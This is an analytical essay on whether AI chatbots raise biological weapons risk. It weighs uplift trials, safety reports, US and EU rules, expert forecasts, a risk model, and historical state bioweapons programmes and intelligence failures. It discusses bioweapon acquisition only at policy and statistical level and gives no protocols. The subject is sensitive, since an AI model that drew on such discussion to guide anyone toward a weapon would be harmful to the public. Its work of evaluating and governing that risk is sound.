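*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., December 2024) reviewed the evidence and found it too weak to support the popular fears. A year later, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that safety evaluations give people a false sense of security.

Peppin and colleagues examined four studies of chatbots. One had no internet-only group, and they say the other three found no significant increase in risk. That is slightly too strong, because one of the three was Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3, and their own table lists its statistical significance as unclear. Their more important objection is that every study stopped at information or planning. An attacker also has to make, test and release the organism, and they knew of no study that connected chatbot access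 with success at those later stages. They therefore want researchers to analyse the whole process.

The contractor Gryphon Scientific worked on three of the four studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. The evidence is therefore less independent than the number of studies makes it look.

Brent and McKelvey dispute the assumption that tacit knowledge protects us. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they identify what people need to succeed at a technical project, and argue that language models can put these requirements into words. They also question three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judge the guidance accurate. They conclude that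 such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Peppin's side can fairly point out that the conversations had no internet-only baseline, the same fault that Peppin and colleagues found in the 2023 classroom exercise. The people asking the questions also knew enough to judge the answers, and the bomber succeeded without a chatbot. If written information and persistence are enough, some people could already succeed with the internet. In that case, the total danger is higher than most people think, but the part that AI adds may be smaller.

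Brent and McKelvey could answer that a government cares about the total danger, whichever source the attacker used, and that a model can adapt and explain instructions in a way that a web page can't. They could also reply to the whole-chain argument that if no study has followed people through the later stages, nobody has shown that those stages will stop them. OpenAI's verdict on o1 relied on the assumption that they will.

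Later results have contradicted part of each reading. Peppin and colleagues were right about the studies they had, but their conclusion that chatbots add little to information and planning no longer holds. The British protocol study, Anthropic's planning trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* all found clear gains on written or computer-based work. Peppin and colleagues' doubts about the step from information to a weapon have held up better, since Active Site's novices did no better on the core laboratory tasks with AI than without it.

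That trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's argument, because its participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey talked to. If the 2024 models could guide people through the whole process, more than 5.2% of the group with AI should probably have completed the core tasks a year later. Brent and McKelvey could object that students working fixed shifts for eight weeks are less determined than a terrorist. The transcripts show that some participants failed because of bad advice. This supports the view that instructions matter as well as manual skill, but it also shows that the models often gave novices wrong guidance.

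Brent and McKelvey call for better benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each element of a project. This recommendation doesn't depend on their claim about the 2024 models, and it is close to the whole-chain analysis Peppin and colleagues asked for.

### How the international report handles the conflict

Thirty countries commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give governments a common account of the science. The first edition, published in January 2025, judged that AI was lowering some barriers to biological weapons for both novices and experts, but that the real-world effect remained unclear. It also warned that rapid improvement on tests was making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from the next models.

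The 2026 edition, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It treats the models' improving performance as well established. It reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. It leaves open how much the danger has actually increased, because practical barriers remain.

The comparison of company and public evaluations is a written synthesis, not a calculation. Researchers can pool trials statistically when they measure roughly the same thing, but averaging a ratio of 4.16 for computer-based questions with 0.79 for laboratory tasks would give a meaningless number. Keeping the findings separate avoids this, but it gives officials no probability to use in a decision, and people on either side can quote only the findings that support their view.

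An annual report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition appeared on 3 February, and the two largest trials of novices came out later that month. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists meeting complained that policymakers in 2025 were relying on research from 2024 about models from 2022. The report is also limited politically, since the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

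### Rules on whose evaluation counts

Under most current rules, the developer does the main evaluation and the public gets a description of it. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone else has a right to examine the evaluation itself.

The European Union goes furthest. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to report to the EU's AI Office. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The Act itself lets the European Commission run its own evaluation of a model, so a company can't keep public evaluators out by declining to cooperate.

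California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require companies to use any. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so understating that risk could bring a fine.

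New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help with problems like the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which an auditor might have noticed. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own policy isn't measuring uplift, and can find the company fully compliant even if its threshold is badly chosen.

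The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards and set the outcomes they must check for. The auditors would need a more exact standard than the companies' own thresholds. If companies chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient.

Officials still have to use judgement to combine a company's conclusion with opposite results from a public trial. Numbers make it easier to see what that judgement involves.

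### A null trial and a company that cannot rule out danger

An official might have to weigh a laboratory trial in which last year's models gave novices no significant gain against a company's statement that it can't rule out dangerous help from its newest model.

To keep the arithmetic short, the official considers only three possibilities: AI doesn't change a novice's chance of success, doubles it or quadruples it. Before reading anything, the official gives these 50%, 35% and 15%. (These figures, like the ones below about the company, are invented.)

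The next step is to estimate how likely the trial's result would be in each case. A trial the size of Active Site's would miss a true doubling about 72% of the time and a true quadrupling about 7% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would fail to show a significant gain 97.5% of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching one of these figures, then scaling the results to total 100%, gives 65%, 34% and 1%. The trial's result nearly rules out the large effect but hardly changes the estimate for the moderate one.

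Those figures are for the old models, and Active Site calls its results a "snapshot" of mid-2025. Suppose the official thinks the new model is equally likely to help novices about as much as the old ones did or to differ so much that the trial's results don't apply to it. Averaging the estimates from before and after the trial then gives 58%, 34% and 8%.

The strength of the company's statement as evidence depends on how often the company would make it about a model that gave novices no help. If the company makes it about nearly every strong model, with a probability of 80%, 90% or 95% in the three cases, the statement adds little information. If the company makes it only after a worrying result, with a probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, the statement should change the estimate a lot.

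| Effect on a novice's chance of success | Before either document | Old models, after the trial | New model, before the statement | After a routine statement | After a selective statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 58% | 54% | 32% |
| Doubles | 35% | 34% | 34% | 36% | 48% |
| Quadruples | 15% | 1% | 8% | 9% | 20% |

Anthropic's first "cannot rule out" statement, in May 2025, was fairly selective, because the company applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and not to Claude Sonnet 4. Once a company uses those safeguards on every flagship model by default, another such statement is closer to routine. Even the May 2025 statement deserves less weight than its selectivity suggests, because Anthropic based it mainly on written plans and test answers. If a second company makes the same statement after using the same supplier's tests, an official shouldn't apply the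 full adjustment again.

The official can find out which column applies by asking the company what result prompted the statement, which earlier models passed the same test, and whether CAISI or the British institute has repeated it. Until the company answers, the most likely error is to apply the old trial directly to the new model. That would put the chance of a fourfold gain at 1%, but under the official's own assumptions it is at least 8%.

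## Forecasts, surveys and warnings about the threat

The official in that example started from invented probabilities. Real officials get theirs from people they trust, either as numerical forecasts or as warnings without numbers. Both show how much uplift people perceive, but people can later check a forecast against events. Events have already contradicted experts' forecasts twice. AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than experts expected, and then helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected.

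### What experts thought AI would do to the risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave a new estimate for each of 13 AI abilities, assuming that AI had reached a particular level of that ability by early 2026. The median expert's answers in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

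| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected safeguards to remove about 90% of the risk AI would add. But those safeguards included a rule that the most capable models stay proprietary, so that companies could control access. No such rule exists, and open-weight models now score more than twice as high as individual virologists on part of the revised test.

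Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that it didn't. After Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

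The two panels had different members, and by the time of the later survey companies had added some of the safeguards that the first panel thought would help. Experts may also have treated the test result as a sign that AI would be far more capable in general while it seemed years away, then stopped doing so once a chatbot had passed. That would also explain why passing a written test looks slightly more dangerous in the table than enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, although the two medians are close enough that the order could be chance. Whatever the reason, the jump to 1.5% is a poor guide to what experts believe now.

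### Predicting the laboratory trial

The later survey was mainly about Active Site's trial. Before anyone knew the results, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
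| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. This is surprising, since they might be expected to know how hard laboratory work is to learn. They may have forgotten, or they may have been thinking of students with supervisors. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the other groups could also be due to chance.

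Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than people expected. The number of people who succeeded with AI clearly supports this, because a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people. But the forecasters may still have been right about how much AI increases the chance of success. Their medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's confidence interval extends to 2.62.

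Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and estimated the risk of a large outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In an account published by METR, one of the people who ran the trial counts this change among the trial's main benefits to decision-makers.

The change is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, and Parry and colleagues interpret this narrowing as growing consensus. However, the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

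If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces other barriers.

Few of them expect such a result soon. After learning the results of the 2025 trial, their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low. Experts' forecasts of AI performance on the virology test were at least five years too late, and SecureBio and RAND have since found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the trial's participants back. Active Site's planned follow-up should show whether the forecasters have overcorrected.

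### From a test result to expected deaths

A survey median doesn't show how anyone got from a laboratory result to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, makes each step explicit for one threat: an individual or a group of up to five who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model is a product of six inputs:

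expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also handle practical tasks such as setting up a laboratory and avoiding detection. R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the inputs separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else, then adds up the results.

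The main AI scenario has two conditions. In a trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months, and it must help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. Mid-2025 models probably did not meet the first condition, since Active Site found no clear gain on tasks that make up only part of that work.

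The table below shows Righetti's central estimates. An arrow marks an input that changes in the AI scenario. The last row is the product of the other rows.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
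| E: becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

For biologists without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of an attempt is about 0.6% a year. With one attempt in five becoming an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.12% a year.

The combined risk from the three groups is 0.16% without the AI scenario and 1.14% with it. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give medians of 0.15% without the scenario (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without the scenario. With it, science graduates account for about 60%, because there are so many of them.

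The uncertainty comes mostly from one input. These are Righetti's 90% ranges for the biologists:

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A: people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 |
| L: laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| O: practical success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 |
| R: would try each year, per million | 0.03 to 3 | 100 |
| E: becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |

Varying L across its range changes the biologists' contribution from 0.03% to 0.3% a year. Varying R across its range changes it from 0.012% to 1.2%. The number of deaths in an epidemic, D, is as uncertain as R, ranging from 100,000 to 10 million.

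R is also the input for which Righetti has the weakest evidence. Past cases of terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while a comparison with known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. Some forecasters gave answers as high as 100, which Righetti thinks may reflect a misunderstanding of the question. Testing AI models cannot narrow this range, but intelligence agencies may have information that would.

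Uplift studies are still useful because they help to estimate how many times AI multiplies the risk. If R is ten times higher than Righetti thinks for every group, it is ten times higher both with and without AI, so the risk still rises about sevenfold. But an official also needs R to estimate how many deaths a safeguard would prevent.

L is also complicated to estimate, because success depends on how long someone keeps trying. Righetti estimates that about 32% of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. In the institute's 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed without AI are therefore unusually persistent. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within about six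 months. Active Site's eight-week trial tested the early part of that period.

The model also includes perceived uplift. Righetti doubles R for science graduates and for the "others" group in the AI scenario, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI made success much more likely. Without that doubling, the yearly risk in the table would rise to 0.69%, not 1.14%, so nearly half of the increase depends on attackers' beliefs about AI. If those beliefs changed but attackers' ability didn't, the risk would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%.

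Righetti's headline figures are 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI scenario and 14,000 with it, or about 52,000 if AI could also help find viruses likely to cause a pandemic. These are medians from the simulations, and medians understate the expected harm when most of it comes from a small chance of a huge epidemic. If the results are roughly lognormal, the averages for the first two cases are about four times higher, at around 8,000 and nearly 60,000. The averages are the right figures for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it prevents.

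Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were 0.1% without the AI scenario and 0.6% with it. They had first read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap, so at least one of them must be badly wrong or overconfident.

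The forecasts and the model are less independent than they look, because Righetti co-wrote the institute's 2025 survey, used its answers in the model and helped run the Active Site trial. One of the reviewers was Rocco Casagrande, who had given the White House one of the earliest warnings about AI and biological weapons.

### Warnings that reached officials

According to a RAND commentary, in 2023 Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of a dozen test tubes into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. Casagrande told officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and ideas for carrying out an attack.

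Hardly anyone had measured AI uplift at the time. In June 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* described the risks as "still largely speculative" and called for studies comparing AI with the internet. The main published test that year was the classroom exercise that Peppin and colleagues criticize for having no comparison group. RAND's comparison of attack plans, which found no significant difference, came out only in January 2024. Yet the RAND commentary presents the briefing as showing how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to such weapons.

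The test tubes showed that a specialist could get the ingredients, but not that a novice could, or that the chatbot was more useful than a search engine would have been. The briefing left out the assembly, which is the kind of work most of Active Site's novices later failed at.

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them within two to three years. His evidence was a six-month project in which Anthropic and biosecurity specialists had questioned the company's models. The project tested what the models knew and had no comparison group.

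Amodei's forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and the evidence on his forecast is mixed. At its start, the novices in Active Site's study got no clear benefit from the best models available. By April 2026, Anthropic thought its newest model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with known weapons, but no laboratory trial has tested that judgement. Amodei was more accurate about the models' knowledge than most of the experts surveyed in 2025, who expected progress on the virology test to take until after 2030. It is still unknown whether he was right about what people can do with that knowledge.

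Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. As Transformer quotes it, he worried that AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that there may be many of them. He also thought that AI could help experts do more damage. By then, uplift had been measured far more, including in Anthropic's planning trial and the British institute's protocol study, which both found large gains in written work. Active Site published its laboratory results the following month.

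The claim about malicious people concerns R, and uplift trials don't test it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, but biological attacks remain extremely rare.

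Amodei's argument doesn't depend on a high rate, though. Under Righetti's central estimates, capable people would make an attempt about once in 120 years without the AI scenario and about once in 18 years with it. The second rate reasonably fits Amodei's phrase "sooner or later", but only about one attempt in five would cause an epidemic. The AI scenario also depends on AI meeting both of Righetti's conditions and on nobody adding safeguards.

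Warnings became more urgent in 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, quotes Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, as anticipating a turning point for AI and biology like the one Anthropic's Mythos model had brought for cybersecurity. He said the next year might also bring another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He gave no probability, and a second hack would make the prediction true even without a biological attack. His warning is therefore harder to test than the forecasters' 0.2% estimate, which is for a different event.

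In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that scientists had not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that they and policymakers were unprepared for the threats.

The surveys cover people in laboratories, think tanks and forecasting tournaments, so they are weak evidence of what ministers, legislators or voters believe. A minister may remember the dozen test tubes but never have seen the 0.3% figure.

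### Whether warnings attract attackers

The best-known evidence that warnings can backfire is an al-Qaeda memo from April 1999. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group became aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make from readily available materials. A Wall Street Journal reporter found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. Al-Qaeda later recruited scientists to work on anthrax, but there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon.

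The memo is one leader's explanation to a colleague, and al-Qaeda might have become interested anyway. Still, he wrote that the weapons caught his attention because they were said to be easy to make. Warnings about AI often make the same claim.

Righetti found mixed evidence on this kind of effect. Some studies suggest that news coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation. But the COVID-19 pandemic, which showed the world what a virus can do, doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Publicity might even divert some attackers from guns or explosives to projects they can't finish, though it would be unwise to rely on that.

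Researchers face the same problem when they publish results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its findings create an "attention hazard", meaning they could draw attackers' interest to AI. The researchers published anyway because hiding the evidence would make it harder to develop safeguards, training and rules about access.

Silence about the threat also does harm because defences take time to build, and a company or government that hears no warning until a trial shows the danger will start too late. The METR account points out that recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. It advises companies to have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows that they need them.

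There is therefore a stronger case for warning officials than for telling the public that the weapons are easy to make. A speaker can explain which defence is missing and what it would cost without claiming that a chatbot has removed the barriers to making a weapon. Accurate reporting may discourage some people, since about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete Active Site's core tasks. Private briefings like Casagrande's avoid most of the publicity, but they exclude the people most likely to ask whether anyone had tried the same task with a search engine.

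## Past weapons programmes and what states believed about their rivals

Casagrande's briefing was about what a small group with a chatbot might do. Governments also have to judge what other governments are doing in secret, and they have often been wrong. In the introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the American non-profit NTI, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif summarise the most thorough public study of such suspicions. The study lists 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Twenty-three had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

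Governments have also overlooked real programmes. Cross and Carus note in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that during the Second World War, Western governments were worried about Germany and seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was.

### The Allies and the German threat

In 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of The Times, claimed in an article that German spies had tested biological weapons in the London and Paris underground. According to Dawn's *Germ warfare*, the article began a chain of events that led Britain to set up a biological research centre at Porton Down in south-west England.

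British fears grew after France fell in 1940. Lord Hankey, who chaired the country's Bacteriological Committee, urged Winston Churchill to investigate biological weapons so that Britain would be "in a position to retaliate", according to The War Zone's *The British Had a Plan to Drop Anthrax-Laced Cattle Feed Over Germany*. Churchill agreed. Britain then produced five million anthrax-filled cakes to infect German cattle, according to History News Network's *Files reveal Britain's secret biological weapons trials in second world war*. The United States started its own programme in 1943.

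Germany had no comparable programme. According to Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau*, Hitler decided against an official programme for unclear reasons, but research continued at more than one institute. Cross and Carus add that the SS pursued offensive work against his orders. The Allies were right that some Germans were interested in these weapons, but they greatly overestimated what Germany could do.

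Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered. In *The Tyranny of Experts*, Nordmann (2008) argues that the early state programmes grew out of fear and misread intelligence rather than real military need. Cross and Carus accept that the Allies organised their programmes because they feared German use, but they think American officials used poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme. They point to scientific advisers who already saw biological weapons as a promising new form of warfare.

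Both explanations could be partly true, because advisers who want a programme still need a threat to point to. Hankey also needed very little evidence for his argument, because he only had to show that Germany was capable of using such weapons. AI companies have similarly added safeguards to their own products because they "could not rule out" that a model was dangerous, although Britain's precaution was to build a weapon.

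### The Soviet Union and the programme America closed

The Allied programmes were a real threat to the Soviet Union. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet leaders learned of the programmes soon after the war and may have wanted to match them. An American scientist, Theodor Rosebury, had also published an article and a book that convinced Soviet leaders that such weapons were useful. Some former Soviet weapons scientists called his writings the main reason the Soviet programme expanded in the 1950s. If they were right, public discussion of the threat encouraged the Soviet government much as al-Zawahiri said it had encouraged al-Qaeda.

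By the late 1960s the Soviet programme had stagnated, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered ending it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up its own offensive programme, and that it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Soviet leaders instead decided to start a new programme based on genetic engineering, at some point between 1969 and 1971 according to Zilinskas. It became by far the largest in the world and ran for more than 20 years, although the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972.

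Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons programme. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed had heard this at KGB briefings.

In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, because it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the two historians' claim that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

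American openness did little to correct the Soviet Union's mistaken belief that the United States was continuing its biological weapons programme. Journalists watched the United States dispose of its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, so seeing that the old laboratories were empty couldn't disprove it.

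Whether this belief caused the expansion is less clear, because the two men who did most to promote the expansion had other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless, and a secret American programme would have been a strong argument against them.

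Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. He infers this from their access to raw intelligence and has no document that proves it. If he is right, many scientists and officers sincerely believed the programme was continuing, while some of their superiors knew it was not and found the false belief convenient.

The belief was also true for part of the period. The United States had an offensive programme in August 1967, when a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match American work on chemical and biological weapons. Soviet leaders may have been responding partly to a real threat if they made their decision early in the period Zilinskas gives, but if they decided in 1971, the threat was out of date. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would probably have wanted the expansion in either case, but they might have found it harder to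 persuade the General Staff.

### Why defensive research can look offensive

Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state arms to protect itself, others see this as preparation for an attack, and they arm in response. Each side can end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. The dilemma requires uncertainty about the other side's intentions, which are hard to judge from biological research because the same work can serve defence or attack. Vaccine developers need dangerous organisms, and an attacker may need the vaccine to protect its own troops.

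The Soviet Union's Kirov Institute developed anthrax vaccines for livestock and soldiers, and later became the lead agency for all Soviet research on biological weapons. A foreign analyst who knew only about the vaccines could reasonably have argued that their purpose was defensive or that it was offensive. Nordmann asks whether a foreign analyst who saw only part of the United States' biodefence work, which includes classified projects, could realistically conclude that the country had an offensive programme.

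Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a rival a 10% chance of having a weapons programme and then sees it build a high-security laboratory. If a peaceful state would be just as likely to build one as a state with a weapons programme, the estimate should stay at 10%. If the analyst assumes that a state with a weapons programme would certainly build the laboratory, but a peaceful state would have only a 25% chance of doing so, the estimate rises to 31%. The whole increase comes from the assumption about peaceful states, which is hard to check because of the secrecy around genuine defensive work.

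Inspections are less useful for biological weapons than for many other weapons. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in an arms control "dead zone" because civilian and military work look alike and share much of the same technology. Verification would have to be intrusive and expensive, and could still miss violations.

The same reasoning could apply when a government uses AI for biodefence, but this concern is still mostly theoretical. In an essay in the NTI collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane warn that misperceptions of other countries' biological capabilities can drive an arms race, and that advances in engineering living systems could influence states' decisions. Their warning covers biotechnology generally. Cross and Carus, who include AI among the technologies they consider, found no sign by October 2025 that any of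 these technologies had started such a race.

Biodefence can also backfire without making rivals feel threatened. In the same collection, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that governments shouldn't rely on persuading enemies that an attack would fail, because defences are generally weak. She thinks this approach could even encourage states and terrorist groups to seek the weapons. She would prefer to emphasise how much the weapons cost to develop and how little they offer.

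### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In 2002 and 2003, the United States accused Iraq of making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb later concluded that American intelligence was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on Iraq's suspected weapons programmes.

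The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study* (2005), traces part of the problem to an earlier underestimate. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres. Analysts had missed most of the programme and were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

| Date | American judgement |
|---|---|
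| 1997 | Iraq is hiding parts of its old programme but will probably wait before restarting production |
| 1999 | Iraq is probably continuing work to develop and produce biological agents |
| December 2000 | A single credible source suggests that Iraq has produced agents, but this is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | Iraq continues to produce at least three agents |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

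The main new evidence after 1999 came from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile production units. The foreign intelligence service questioning him wouldn't give the Americans direct access to him. The number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was, because they all depended on one man's honesty. His reports influenced assessments even in areas where he didn't claim inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

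Three other sources seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. One later retracted his claim. Another was connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. American officials had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but the October estimate still included his information.

The idea that Iraq had mobile laboratories may have come from a UN weapons inspector, Scott Ritter. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), a blog post about Leitenberg's research, recounts that Ritter thought such laboratories might explain why inspectors were finding so little, and that he discussed his suspicions with Ahmed Chalabi, the exile group's leader, in 1998. If this account is right, the apparent testimony from inside Iraq that reached Washington four years later may have been based on Ritter's guess.

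Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Nobody had told him about the fabricator or about some CIA officers' serious doubts about Curveball. The invasion began the following month. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War, and they found no mobile laboratories. Two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as probable weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

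The commission blamed the analysts' reasoning and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their conclusions. The analysts had begun with a sensible suspicion but came to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Soviet officials had similarly taken America's empty laboratories as a sign of concealment.

The commission's findings do more to explain how the analysts came to believe the laboratories existed than to explain the decision to invade. The October estimate also wrongly claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and its production of chemical weapons, so it is hard to say how much the biological claim contributed to that decision.

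### Practical skill in threat assessments

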